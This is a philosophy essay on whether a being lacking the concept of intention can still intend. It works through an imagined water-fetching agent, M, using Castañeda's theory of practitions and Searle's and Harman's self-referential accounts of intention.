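# Minimal agency: can a being intend without the concept of intention?

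## What the question asks

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, rather than merely have something happen to you. Intention is one of its central topics. To intend to do something is, roughly, to be settled on doing it, in a way that guides what you do and how you plan. Human adults have intentions and can also think about them. A woman who intends to move to Lisbon can wonder whether the intention is foolish, tell a friend about it, and see the decision as her own. Philosophers disagree about whether the ability to intend depends on the ability to think about intending. Some hold that a being with no concept of intention could still have intentions, while others hold that it could at most behave as though it had them.

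### A being that fetches water

Suppose a being, M, thinks in the morning "I shall fetch water at noon", and keeps to this through the morning. It stays close enough to the well to get back in time, and when it has used the bucket for something else, it puts the bucket back by the door. At noon it picks up the bucket and goes. M has the concepts this thought requires, such as water and noon, and it thinks of itself as "I". But it has no thoughts about intentions or agents. It never thinks "I intend to fetch water", or that somebody else intends to, and it never thinks of itself as a being that acts. If a storm starts at eleven, M may think "I shall stay in", and stay in, but it will not think that it has changed its mind.

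M is a case invented for exposition. Calling M possible at this stage would beg the question, because a description can read smoothly and still contain a contradiction. An example is the description of a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves.

If M is possible, it is a minimal agent, a being that has "I"-thoughts and intentions but lacks the concepts of intention and of agent. A full agent can also think about its intentions, assess them, and regard itself as their author. Biologists and cognitive scientists use "minimal agency" for something much simpler. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions on an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate that activity according to some norm. The paper finds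 that even very simple proto-cells can meet all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that the goal of such a system is just to continue existing, and that the system need not represent that goal. *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart* (Mann, 2024) notes growing interest in accounts of this kind.

A bacterium has no "I"-thoughts, so it falls far short of M. The biological accounts also build up from the living cell, whereas we arrive at M by starting with a human adult and taking concepts away. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about the simpler forms. This difficulty applies to M, which is easier to describe by what it lacks, so what it has needs a fuller account.

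### What an intention is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. The first is intention for the future, as when M at nine o'clock is settled on fetching water at noon. The second is intentional action, as when M at noon is intentionally fetching water. The third is the further intention with which someone acts, as when M walks to the well with the intention of filling the bucket. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, thought it "implausible to say that the word is equivocal" across such cases. If she was right, the three forms have something in common, which a theory of intention should explain.

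Donald Davidson at first tried to explain intention without a separate state of intending. He held that to act with an intention is to act because of a desire for some result and a belief that the action will serve it. This view could not account for someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Davidson later conceded that such "pure" intending exists, and that the same state is present when the person finally acts. Most philosophers have followed him in treating intention as a state of mind and explaining the other two guises through it. A minority, most famously Michael Thompson, hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little one has done. They point out that people say "she is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has taken a single step. Critics reply that some plans require no earlier steps, such as a plan to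 blink at three o'clock tomorrow. The definition of intention as a state of being settled follows the majority, but the puzzle about M does not depend on it. On Thompson's view, the question would be whether M could be on its way to fetching water, in the relevant sense, without a concept of being on the way to doing something.

An intention settles what an agent will do, which even a strong desire may not. M may want all morning to lie in the shade, and want this more than water, without being settled on doing it, because desires can conflict and leave the matter open. If M intends to go to the well, the matter is settled, at least until something reopens it, and M can plan the rest of the morning around the trip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers of action now widely accept that no combination of desires and beliefs can play this role.

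An intention also differs from a prediction, though English uses the same form of words for both. "I shall be thirsty by noon" is a forecast, which M bases on how hot the morning is, and if M is not thirsty by noon, its belief was false. "I shall fetch water at noon" expresses an intention and does not rest on evidence in that way, even if, as some philosophers think, whoever intends to do something also believes that he will do it. A person can also foresee a result of his own action without intending it. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned, but keeps pumping because he wants his pay. He expects the people in the house to die, but intends only to pump the water, though many would still say that he poisons them intentionally.

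Goal-directed behaviour is harder to distinguish from intention. In his introduction to the field in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Luca Ferrero describes it as behaviour that moves towards an outcome, compensates for obstacles, and stops when it gets there. He adds that some physical systems settle towards an equilibrium in much the same way, which raises the question of whether a system must represent the goal it pursues. Ferrero also separates a weak from a strong reading of "intentional". The weak reading covers any purposive behaviour, perhaps with a represented goal, and applies to many animals. The strong reading covers a set of human abilities, including planning, a special knowledge of one's own actions, giving and asking for reasons, and "the understanding of goals as goals". M fits neither reading, because it plans, which is more than the weak reading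 requires, but does not understand its goals as goals. Much of the question about M is whether a being can plan without that understanding.

### Having a state and having the concept of it

A cow digests grass without the concept of digestion. A newborn baby can be in pain without the concept of pain. Having that concept would involve being able to think of a pain as a pain, to think that someone else is in pain, or to think that yesterday's pain has gone. In general, a being can be in a state without having the concept of that state, and it would take an argument to show that intention is an exception.

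Intending might require the concept of intention, even though digestion requires no thought and pain requires no thought about pain. An intention is always an intention to do something, and on the usual view a being needs the concepts that make up this content. It could not think "I shall fetch water at noon" without some concept of water. So if the concept of intention is part of the content of every intention, a being needs that concept to intend anything.

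George Wilson and Carl Ginet have argued for something close to this. They claim that a person always intends to do A intentionally, never simply to do A. They used this to object that theories explaining intentional action in terms of intention are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention offers two replies. One is that the circle may be harmless, because a philosopher who analyses intentional action is not trying to teach the concept to someone who lacks it. This may save the theories, but it doesn't help M, who does lack the concept. The other reply is that "intentionally" is not part of what a person intends. A man who intends to skip breakfast, and then skips it because he forgot about it, has done what he intended, though not intentionally. If that description is right, he intended only to skip breakfast.

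The difficulty returns with actions such as paying, hiring and marrying. Anscombe seems to have held that nobody can do these things unintentionally. If that is right, a being that properly grasps what paying is might need the concept of intention after all. Others reply that people can do even these things unintentionally. Fetching water is an easier case for M than marrying would be, and a defender of minimal agents may have to accept that such agents can perform only a narrow range of actions.

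Another reason to doubt that a being can intend without the concept of intention is that intending involves commitment. It is hard to see how anyone could make a promise with no idea of what a promise is, since part of promising is understanding oneself as bound. Intention seems to lie somewhere between promising and pain, which one can feel without the concept of pain. Intention binds in a way, because someone who intends to be at the well at noon and plans to be elsewhere then has gone wrong, but it requires no ceremony or second party. In Ferrero's example, a dog that chases someone may have reasons for the chase but is not aware of them as reasons, so nobody can ask it to justify itself. M might similarly have intentions without being aware of them as intentions. An opponent will answer that an intention does not bind M if M can never recognise it as binding.

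### Thinking of oneself as "I"

The "I" in M's thought also needs explaining, because a being can think about itself without thinking of itself as "I". In Greek legend, Oedipus, king of Thebes, hunts for the man who killed the previous king, Laius, and lays a curse on the killer. He does not know that a stranger he once killed on the road was Laius, so he does not realise that his thoughts about the killer are about himself. In Richard Jebb's translation of Sophocles' *Oedipus Tyrannus*, he comes to fear that he has laid himself "under a terrible curse without realizing it".

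The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach reports a milder case of his own in *Contributions to the Analysis of the Sensations*. Tired after a night on the railway, he got into an omnibus and saw himself in a large mirror. He took the reflection for another man at the far end and wondered what degenerate pedagogue that was. Mach concluded that he knew the look of his profession better than his own appearance.

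Both men were thinking about themselves without realizing it, and neither would have used the word "I" to express his thought. Hector-Neri Castañeda introduced the pronoun "he*" for reporting what someone thinks about himself as himself. Ordinary English can use "he himself" instead, much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) uses "she herself". For example, Oedipus believed that the killer of Laius should suffer, but not that he himself should.

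The difference matters for action. Suppose M reads on a list that M will fetch water at noon, but has forgotten that "M" is its own name. It may believe the list and still sit there at noon, waiting for M to go. On a widely held view, only a first-person thought would get it to go, though Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever dispute that such thoughts have any special tie to action. Mach could correct his mistake by thinking "that is me", which mentions neither intentions nor agents. But a being might still need some conception of itself as an agent to think this. Philosophers disagree about what the capacity for "I"-thoughts depends on.

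### Three claims about intending

People who doubt that M is possible may have any of three easily confused claims in mind. The simplest, which this report calls the concept claim, is that intending requires the concept of intention. It directly contradicts the description of M.

According to the self-reference claim, every intention represents itself as part of its content. On this view M's morning thought, fully spelled out, would be something like "this intention will bring it about that I fetch water". The concept claim follows only if a being needs the concept of intention to represent an intention. Many philosophers accept non-conceptual content, a way of representing something that does not require the concepts one would use to describe it. Someone can see a precise shade of green, for instance, without having a concept of that shade. If an intention can represent itself in some such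 way, M might have intentions that refer to themselves and still lack the concept of intention. One can also accept the concept claim and reject the self-reference claim, by treating possession of the concept as a condition on the thinker that adds nothing to the content of each thought. Davidson treated language as a condition of this sort, since he thought that only a being with language has beliefs, desires and intentions.

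The agent claim is that whoever intends must conceive of itself as an agent. The concept M lacks here is of a kind of being, whereas the concept claim was about a kind of mental state. A creature might divide the world into things that do something and things that merely get pushed about, and count itself among the first, without any idea that a state of mind lies behind the doing. It would meet the requirement of the agent claim but not that of the concept claim.

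Whether the agent claim rules M out depends on what "conceive" means. Lucy O'Brien, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Consciousness and Intentionality* summarises, argues for a non-conceptual "agent awareness" that arises simply in considering and choosing what to do. M considers and chooses, so it may well have this awareness. The claim rules M out only if it also requires M to be able to apply the concept of an agent to itself.

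### Two senses of "endorse"

Philosophers often explain intending as a kind of endorsing, but "endorse" has two senses, with very different implications for M. In the first-order sense, to endorse the thought "I shall fetch water at noon" is to accept it in the way that leads to fetching water. The thought is about water and noon, and the thinker need not also think about accepting it. Castañeda uses "endorse" in this sense in his theory that to intend is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A".

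In the reflective sense, a person endorses a desire or an intention, thinking of it as a desire or an intention. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. A person can want to have a certain desire and want it to move him, and Frankfurt says that he then identifies with it. In Michael Bratman's related account, a person governs herself through policies about which of her desires to count as reasons when she deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency treats both as accounts of what is distinctive of persons or of self-government, and the claim that every intention needs such approval goes further.

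If M grows sleepy at half past eleven but still goes to the well at noon, it has endorsed "I shall fetch water at noon" in the first-order sense. It lacks the concepts to ask whether it wants to be moved by sleepiness. Someone who argues that M cannot intend, because intending is endorsing and M cannot endorse, must therefore mean reflective endorsement, and must give a reason for thinking that first-order endorsement is impossible without it.

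## Intending as endorsing the thought "I shall do A"

M has its best chance of being able to intend under the theory in Hector-Neri Castañeda's *Thinking and Doing* (1975). Castañeda wanted to explain how thinking about what to do can lead to doing it, and he modelled intending on believing. Believing is accepting a thought that is true or false, and intending, he held, is accepting a different kind of thought, one that links the thinker to an action as something to do. If that is all intending is, M can intend, provided that it can have and accept such thoughts without the concept of intention.

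### Propositions and practitions

Castañeda called thoughts of this second kind "practitions", to match "propositions". *Castañeda's Dystopia* (Kapitan, 1984) contrasts "M fetches water" with "M to fetch water". The first expresses a proposition, which people can believe or assert. The second expresses a practition, which people can intend, command or advise, and which is neither true nor false. Both are about M and fetching water, and differ only in how they link the two. Castañeda called the link in a practition the practical copula, a copula being whatever joins a subject to a predicate. He thought neither kind of link reduces to the other.

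On this view commands and intentions have contents of the same general sort. If a neighbour shouts "M, fetch water!", she puts forward a practition about M. If M thinks "I shall fetch water", it has a practition about itself in the first person, and only first-person practitions can be what M itself intends. (Castañeda used the word "intention" for this content and "intending" for the state, which can confuse readers who call the state an intention.)

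*Agency and First-Person Reference* (Kapitan, 2012) gives reasons for using the ungrammatical-looking form "I to fetch water". Kapitan's example is his own habit of deliberating, shortly before he leaves home, whether to go to his office by bicycle or by car. "Going to my office by bicycle" names a type of action, but it doesn't fit after "whether". "To go to my office by bicycle" does fit, because it presents the ride as something to be done. It still leaves out the time, since he is deciding about the next fifteen minutes, and the person, since he regards it as possible that he himself should go. The full content is therefore "myself to go to my office by bicycle within the next 15 minutes", or in general "X, to do A at time t".

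M's morning thought has the form "I to fetch water at noon", which doesn't require the concept of intention. Kapitan says that the agent of the action must appear in the thought, but M can meet this requirement without thinking of anything as an agent. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kapitan points out that if a pen was made in Ohio, he can think of it as a pen, and so think of something made in Ohio, without thinking of it as made in Ohio. Likewise, M thinks of something that is in fact an agent, but thinks of it only as "I".

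On this theory, a being with no "I" could not intend anything, because it could have no first-person practitions. Castañeda discussed a consciousness of this kind, which he called "Externus". Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, cites his discussion to support the claim that something could be conscious without being self-conscious. Unlike Externus, M has first-person thoughts.

### What Castañeda owed to Sellars

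Castañeda built on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, who used the word "shall" to express intentions and distinguish them from predictions. In *The Question of Conation in Action Theory*, Good explains how one theory led to the other. Sellars objected that Davidson's early account, which pairs desire with belief, is not specific enough about what sort of mental event causes an action. He proposed that the cause is an intending to do something here and now, such as pick up a newspaper. Sellars did not describe the inner structure of such an intending, and Castañeda's practitions supply one.

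Sellars and Castañeda put the practical element in different places. Sellars attached "shall" to a whole sentence, as in "Shall [I fetch water at noon]", where the brackets contain an ordinary description. Castañeda put it inside the thought, at the link between "I" and the action. This difference affects how they could treat conditional intentions. *Conditional Promises and Conditional Intentions* (Sellars 2023), a reissued essay, answers an objection of Castañeda's on this point. Suppose Sellars intends to visit Bruce Aune if he finishes his essay. He would write this as "Shall [I finish my essay → I visit Bruce Aune]", and he held that the logic of intentions depends on the logic of what is inside the brackets. By that logic, the formula is equivalent to "Shall [I do not visit Bruce Aune → I do not finish my essay]". But hardly anyone who intends the visit intends to leave the essay unfinished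 if the visit falls through. In Castañeda's notation the two halves have different forms, because finishing is a circumstance ("I finish") and visiting is the thing to do ("I to visit").

Either notation is adequate for M. In Sellars's formula, "shall" expresses an intention without describing one, and the same distinction applies to belief. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, notes that someone who believes that snow is white expresses the belief by saying "Snow is white", and ascribes it to himself by saying "I believe that snow is white". In the same way, "I will write a letter" expresses an intention, and "I intend to write a letter" ascribes one. M can express an intention but cannot ascribe one to itself. Aune's remark is more useful to the case for M because he rejects Castañeda's practitions.

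### From thinking it to doing it

To intend, a being must endorse a practition, not just have it in mind. M might sit by the river and idly consider "I to swim across" without intending to do it. Good explains the difference using Castañeda's account of an intentional jump. The person first focuses on himself, in the first-person way, and on jumping as a type of action, which produces the thought "I (to) jump". If he then thinks it endorsingly, his endorsement triggers the bodily mechanisms of jumping, and he jumps unless something prevents it.

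M intends to fetch water at noon, so its intention must last through the morning without making it walk to the well at nine. Castañeda's view, as Baker summarises it, allows for this because it treats intending as a dispositional state, roughly a standing readiness to think "I shall do A" endorsingly. M need not keep repeating the thought while it sweeps the floor, just as someone who believes that snow is white need not keep thinking about snow. Nor does M need to put the thought into words. Baker points out that she may intend to get to a lecture on time without ever saying so to herself. When M notices that it is noon, the thought becomes "I to fetch water now", and endorsing that thought makes M set off for the well.

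It is less obvious that M can endorse a thought without thinking about what it is doing. According to Kapitan's 1984 paper, a person endorses a practition only if he takes it to be legitimate, just as he believes a proposition only if he takes it to be true. Legitimacy is Castañeda's counterpart of truth, and his definition of it is complicated. It starts from a group of agents, the ends they have at a given time, and a true description of their situation, including the laws of nature. To this one adds the supposition that they achieve their ends, and then works out what follows:

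1. If it follows that M fetches water at noon, then "M to fetch water at noon" is legitimate, and necessarily so. If it follows that M does not, the practition is not legitimate.
2. If neither follows, the practition is still legitimate when some of the agents endorse it and none of them endorses its opposite.
3. If this does not settle the matter either, the practition is legitimate just in case M does in fact fetch water at noon.

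Castañeda appealed to a wider set of ends for cases where someone intends an action without qualification. The set includes the ends of other people the agent cares about. The ends are ranked and adjusted until they fit together, with as little change as possible to those that matter most.

M need not know this definition, which mentions agents, their ends and what they endorse. Only the philosopher describing M needs it. Kapitan reports Castañeda's remark that someone can take a thing to be true without ascribing the property of truth to it, or even having an exact idea of what truth is. Kapitan extends the remark to taking a practition as legitimate, which he describes as implicitly assuming that looking into the relevant facts would reveal no reason against the action. M can make this assumption just by being ready to stop if it learns of something that counts against fetching water.

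The argument here depends largely on the comparison with belief. If a child can believe that the cat is on the mat without the concept of truth, it would be odd to require the concept of legitimacy, or of intention, for intending. This will not persuade philosophers who deny that the child can believe this, such as Davidson, who thought that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief. But anyone who uses that view against M must also accept it for belief, and conclude that many animals and small children believe nothing.

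### M changes course

A single thought about water does not show that M can manage a morning in which its plans collide. Suppose M lives in a hut with a hole in the roof. Under the hole stands a bin of grain, which is too heavy to move. The well is some way off, and goats muddy it every day soon after noon. At half past ten M sees dark clouds over the hills, and reasons as follows:

1. I to fetch water at noon.
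2. Rain will reach the hut at about one o'clock.
3. The grain will stay dry only if I close the hole before the rain comes.
4. I to keep the grain dry.
5. So, I to close the hole before the rain comes.
6. Closing the hole takes two hours, so if I close it in time, I am on the roof at noon.
7. If I fetch water at noon, I am at the well at noon, and not on the roof.
8. Wet grain rots, and there will be no more until the harvest. The water jar is half full, and the rain will fill the barrel.
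9. I to close the hole before the rain comes, and I not to fetch water at noon.

Lines 1, 4, 5 and 9 are practitions, and the rest are propositions. Line 1 is the intention M has had since early morning, and line 2 is the new fact. Line 5 follows from line 4, given what M knows about the rain and the roof. Lines 6 and 7 show that M cannot carry out both 1 and 5, because it cannot be on the roof and at the well at the same time.

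Logic does not settle which course M should drop. As Aune remarks, people do not normally deduce their choices from the information they have. M decides by comparing two outcomes, a bin of rotten grain and a day with only half a jar of water until the rain comes, and it cares more about the grain. To do this, M must be able to treat one outcome as worse than another, but it does not need to rank its intentions or think of the grain as one of its ends. In Castañeda's terms, keeping the grain dry stands higher among M's ends, and fetching water at noon is no longer legitimate once the description of the situation includes the rain, but M itself only has to respond to the clouds.

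M does not need the concept of intention to notice the conflict, because it notices only that it cannot be in two places at noon. A full agent might correctly report this as a conflict between two of her intentions, but she could have discovered it as M did, by thinking about roofs and wells.

The last line, where M gives up its plan, may seem more troublesome, since M apparently has to identify the intention it is giving up. Belief again offers a parallel. Kapitan's later paper discusses an example from O'Brien, in which a woman believes P, believes that if P then Q, and believes that not-Q. Seeing that these cannot all be true, she drops the belief that not-Q and judges that Q. O'Brien concludes that she can do this without ascribing any of the beliefs to herself, because she is thinking about P and Q. If so, M can stop endorsing "I to fetch water at noon" while thinking about the grain.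 M will have changed its mind, though it cannot describe what happened as a change of mind.

M must also treat both courses as open to it while it deliberates. This need not involve the thought that it has the power to bring things about, which would be close to thinking of itself as an agent. Baker considers a similar requirement in the case of Woodrow Wilson, who intended to make the world safe for democracy. Some philosophers would say Wilson had to believe this was in his power. Baker requires only that he not believe the outcome was fixed whatever he intended. She chose this weaker condition to leave room for beings, such as young children, who may intend things without yet having the concept of causality. M meets it as long as it does not regard its own whereabouts at noon as already fixed.

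### Does the difference lie in the content?

In *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, first published in 1983, Bratman (1999) raises questions about the details of Castañeda's theory and then challenges its basic conception of practical thinking. On that conception, as he describes it, believing and intending are the same generic attitude, endorsement, and differ only in what the person endorses. Someone who believes that she will run endorses the proposition that she will run, while someone who intends to run endorses "I to run".

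One might doubt that believing and intending are the same attitude, because evidence bears on them differently. Suppose M learns that it has fallen asleep before noon on most hot days. That is evidence against the proposition "I will fetch water at noon", and M should become less sure of it. But it does not count in the same way against the intention, and may be a reason to sit somewhere less comfortable. Castañeda answers that believing aims at truth and intending at legitimacy, so the same attitude responds to different considerations depending on its content. This explains less well why intentions should be steadier than beliefs. M ought to revise a belief about the weather whenever it gets new evidence, but it does well not to reconsider fetching the water every ten minutes, even though something relevant may have turned up. It is hard to see how the practical copula alone could account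 for this difference.

Kapitan reports that Castañeda gave some ground on a narrower matter, amending his definition of legitimacy in 1983 to accommodate some of Bratman's points. The new definition starts from the practitions that the agents have adopted, rather than from facts about who endorses which ends. It counts a further practition as legitimate if it follows from those practitions together with true propositions. Where nothing follows either way, what the agent does determines whether the practition is legitimate. The new definition fits M's reasoning, since line 5 follows in just this way from "I to keep the grain dry" and some facts about the roof.

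Kapitan thinks that even the amended definition has unacceptable moral consequences. He imagines a society of masters and contented slaves in which one slave, Harmonious, would become a successful reformer if he read his master's books. Nobody in the society wants him to read them, including Harmonious himself. On Castañeda's theory, "I not to read the books" is then necessarily legitimate for him, so he ought not to read them, everything considered. This is a serious objection to a theory that ties what people ought to do to the harmony of their ends. It doesn't affect M, because it concerns which practitions deserve endorsement, and M only needs to be able to endorse some.

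Bratman's own theory, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats intending as a distinct attitude. An intention controls what a person does when the time comes, tends to persist until then, leads her to look for means, and rules out options that do not fit with it. M's plan to fetch water works in all these ways, whether or not M knows it. If Bratman is right that intending and believing are different attitudes, M has the attitude of intending without the concept of intention.

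Aune seriously doubts that practitions, the supposed contents of intentions, exist. He is "utterly confident" that the premises and conclusions of real practical reasoning never have the form "I to do A". He traces the belief in practitions to a mistake about grammar. In "I know what Jones intended", "what" seems to refer to a thing that Jones intended. Aune says that it introduces a question, and that knowing what Jones intended is knowing the answer to "What did Jones intend?". He would write M's intention as "I will fetch water at noon" and keep "I shall" for mere predictions, which reverses Sellars's usage. The statement of intention counts as realized if M fetches the water and unrealized if it does not, so ordinary logic can handle it. M's reasoning still works when its practitions are rewritten as "I will" sentences, which are still about water, grain and a roof.

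A more radical proposal also drops the special attitude. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler argue that to intend to do something is just to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On their view, M's belief about the water is an intention because it rests on M's thoughts about what to do, whereas M's belief that it will be thirsty rests on the heat of the morning. Of these theories, this one is the hardest to apply to M, because M may be unable to base a belief on practical reasoning without recognising it as practical reasoning. But people often believe things on the basis of perception before they have the concept of perception, and we would need an argument that practical reasoning is different.

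### Does "endorsing" only rename intending?

If intending to jump is endorsing the thought "I to jump", and endorsing that thought is accepting it in the way that leads to jumping, then "endorsing" may seem to be only a new word for intending. Brand raised a related objection. He wanted to know what a mental event must be like to be the immediate cause of an action, and he thought that Castañeda had mentioned only focusing. A man in a room with a low ceiling can focus on himself jumping up and touching it, and still not jump. Brand concluded that Castañeda had left out the conative part of intending, the part that moves a person to act.

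Good replies that Brand overlooked endorsement. Focusing only produces the practition, and the man leaves the floor because he endorses it. The correction is fair, but it makes the charge of renaming more pressing. Good writes that practitions "by their nature, when endorsed, produce action", and a critic will ask what that nature is. The words "unless something prevents it" also need limits. A locked door, a cramp or a sudden fright can explain why somebody who endorsed "I to jump" did not jump, but if every failure to jump counts as proof that something prevented it, no case could show the theory to be wrong.

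Castañeda's best defence is that "endorse" does not get its meaning from intending alone. We already understand what it is to accept a proposition, and the theory extends the same attitude to practitions. Unlike a new word for intending, this extension implies that intentions can be premises and conclusions in reasoning, as in M's nine lines, and that merely considering a course of action is roughly like merely considering a proposition. But this defence relies on the assumption that made Bratman's challenge possible, that believing and intending are one attitude. If they are two, the comparison with belief no longer explains what endorsing a practition is. Brand looked for help in the psychology of motivation, where John Atkinson and David Birch held that a person does whatever he has the strongest tendency to do at the time, and that the thought of eating steak can strengthen the tendency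 to eat it. Brand rejected the second claim because merely contemplating something does not move anyone to act, so he still lacked the account he wanted.

The charge of renaming is a more serious problem for Castañeda than for M. If "endorsing a first-person practition" is only a longer name for intending, then Castañeda has not explained what intending consists in. It does not follow that whoever intends must have the concept of intending, any more than a poor definition of digestion would show that cows need the concept of digestion. But we could not first establish that M endorses "I to fetch water at noon" and then infer that it intends to, so the case for saying that M intends would have to rest on what it does with the thought: it stays near the well, puts the bucket back by the door, and gives up the trip when it sees that the grain will get wet.

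## The view that every intention refers to itself

When M thinks "I to fetch water at noon", as Castañeda would write it, M thinks of itself, an action and a time. Gilbert Harman, in 1976, and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), held that the content of an intention must also refer to the intention itself. On their view, a person intends that she will do the thing because of this very intention. This self-reference claim casts doubt on whether M can intend, because M has no concept of intention with which to think of its own.

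### Raising an arm

Harman's version is simpler. He held that to intend to do A is to intend that one will do A because of that very intention. If a woman intends to raise her arm, the content of her intention is "I will raise my arm because of this intention". The words "this intention" refer to the intention whose content they help state, much as "this sentence has five words" refers to itself.

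Searle reaches a similar result by asking what it takes to satisfy a state of mind. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and a desire is satisfied if the person gets what she wants. It usually doesn't matter how this comes about, so if M wants rain, rain from any cause satisfies her desire. But *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle's theory, explains that he thought the cause does matter for perception, memory and intention. If I seem to see a cat on the mat, my experience is satisfied only if the cat's being there causes it. An intention, by contrast, is satisfied only if it causes what it represents.

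Searle also distinguishes two kinds of intention. A prior intention comes before the action, while an intention in action accompanies the movement and guides it. He needed both because people do many things without first intending to. In his example, a man thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces about the room. The nearest ordinary word for an intention in action, according to the same notes, is "trying". For raising an arm, the two contents are roughly these:

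- Prior intention: I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it.
- Intention in action: my arm goes up, and this intention in action causes it to go up.

The prior intention is about an action, and the intention in action is about a movement. Searle took an action to consist of an intention in action together with the movement it causes, so he could spell out the content of the prior intention further. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, quotes the longer version, in which the prior intention causes an intention in action, which causes the arm to go up. The prior intention therefore refers to two intentions, itself and the one it will produce. If M's plan for noon has a content like that, it is much more complicated than it looked.

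### The man who killed his uncle

The main argument for self-reference comes from cases where someone gets the result he intended in the wrong way. The best known is Roderick Chisholm's. A man intends to kill his uncle. The plan agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His intention caused him to kill his uncle, but the killing was an accident, and he did not carry out his intention.

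The self-referential view easily handles a simpler kind of luck. Suppose the man is driving calmly, thinking about dinner, when his uncle steps out from behind a van and the car kills him. If the man intended only to kill his uncle, he has done what he intended. But if he intended that this very intention would cause him to kill his uncle, he has not, because the intention played no part in the collision.

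In Chisholm's case, however, the intention did cause the death, by way of the man's nerves, so the case satisfies Harman's formula read literally. Searle can exclude it because he requires the prior intention to work through an intention in action, and the driver had no intention in action to kill anyone. Pacherie applies this answer to a case of Davidson's. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight. He knows that he could manage this by loosening his hold, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen without his trying to let go. Both cases fail to be intentional actions mainly because the intention in action is missing. Self-reference adds only that the prior intention includes being carried out through an intention in action.

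Even an intention in action can bring about its result in the wrong way. In an example that Pacherie adapts from Searle, electrodes on a man's scalp detect the brain activity that goes with trying to raise his arm. They then switch on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up his metal watch and his arm with it. His intention in action causes his arm to go up, as the formula requires, but Searle himself was reluctant to say that the man had carried out that intention. Pacherie concludes that the formula is incomplete, and that the intention must also represent the process by which the arm is to go up.

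Another of her cases gives self-reference better support. A speaker gets thirsty and is about to drink from the glass in front of him when a loud noise startles him and he forgets about drinking. Five minutes later he forms a new intention to drink, and does. He acts only on the second intention, though the glass, his posture and the intended movement are the same both times. It is hard to say what went wrong with the first intention except that it was not the one that led to the drink, and the words "this very intention" express that.

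### What the intention requires and what M must represent

The argument against M has two general premises: that every intention represents itself as the cause of what the person will do, and that representing an intention requires the concept of intention. M lacks the concept, so M intends nothing, and its morning thought about water must be something else, perhaps a strong desire combined with a prediction. The conclusion follows, but both general premises are open to doubt.

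Someone could accept everything said about the uncle and the glass and still doubt that intentions represent themselves. Those cases concern what must happen for someone to carry out an intention, which leaves open whether he must represent all of it. In many countries a will takes effect only if two witnesses sign it, but a will that leaves the house to a niece need not mention witnesses. Perhaps M likewise carries out its intention only if the intention causes it to go to the well, while M's thought concerns only water and noon.

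Suppose M forgets its plan at ten. At noon it notices that the jar is empty, makes a new decision to fetch water, and goes. We can say that M never carried out its morning intention, because we can trace what led it to the well. This can be true even if M never thought about which of its intentions would make it go.

According to Pacherie, Searle accepted that features outside a state's content can help determine what would satisfy it, but insisted that self-reference is part of the content. David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell agreed that the causal requirement exists, but objected that putting it into the content made ordinary seeing and acting too sophisticated.

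Alfred Mele argues that the main arguments for self-reference fail, and that we can describe the contents of intentions without it. He treats what a person intends as a plan, which may be very simple or have many steps. If the nephew planned to poison his uncle's port, running over a pedestrian does not fit the plan. The plan has to include the port and the poison, but not the intention. The case is harder if he planned to run his uncle over on that road. The accident might then fit the plan closely, and we would have to add that the plan must guide his driving and not merely upset him. But this too is a requirement on how the intention works, and it is not clear why the nephew would have to think of it.

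Some intentions may be fulfilled even if they do not cause what they are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, the man who forgot about breakfast still fulfilled his intention to skip it, and someone who intends to be smiling fulfils his even if the smile is involuntary. Harman would have to say that neither did what he intended. Our judgements seem to vary with the case. The forgetful man might well say that he skipped breakfast, as he had meant to, but it would be odd for the nephew to say that he killed his uncle, as he had meant to. If the encyclopedia is right at least about breakfast, then not every intention must cause the action in order to be fulfilled.

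Harman's formula also has a grammatical problem, because it turns "I intend to go home" into a statement about what I intend to be the case. According to the encyclopedia entry, "I intend that I go home" sounds like a general practice, and "I intend that I will have got home" suggests I don't mind whether I get there by my own doing. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, objects that adding "this very intention" does not help. An intention that I go to the store leaves a gap between my will and the action, and naming that same intention as the means repeats the gap. One can close it by saying "because I intend to go to the store", but this brings back the ordinary wording that the formula was meant to replace.

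If M intends to fetch water, rather than intending that some statement about M come true, the intention may not need to refer to itself. The content Kapitan gives for his intention to ride to work includes a person, an action and a time, but no intention. Some philosophers take "intending that" to be the basic form, and the encyclopedia gives their version of the example as "I intend that I will get home by going home". That content doesn't mention the intention either.

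### Referring to an intention without the concept

Even if Searle is right that intentions represent themselves, it does not follow that M needs the concept of intention, and Searle himself denied that it follows. In 1991 he replied that his critics had confused what an intention represents with how it represents it. "This intention causes my arm to go up" is a theorist's description. According to Pacherie, the reply means that someone who raises her arm needs neither the concept of self-reference nor any thought about her intention.

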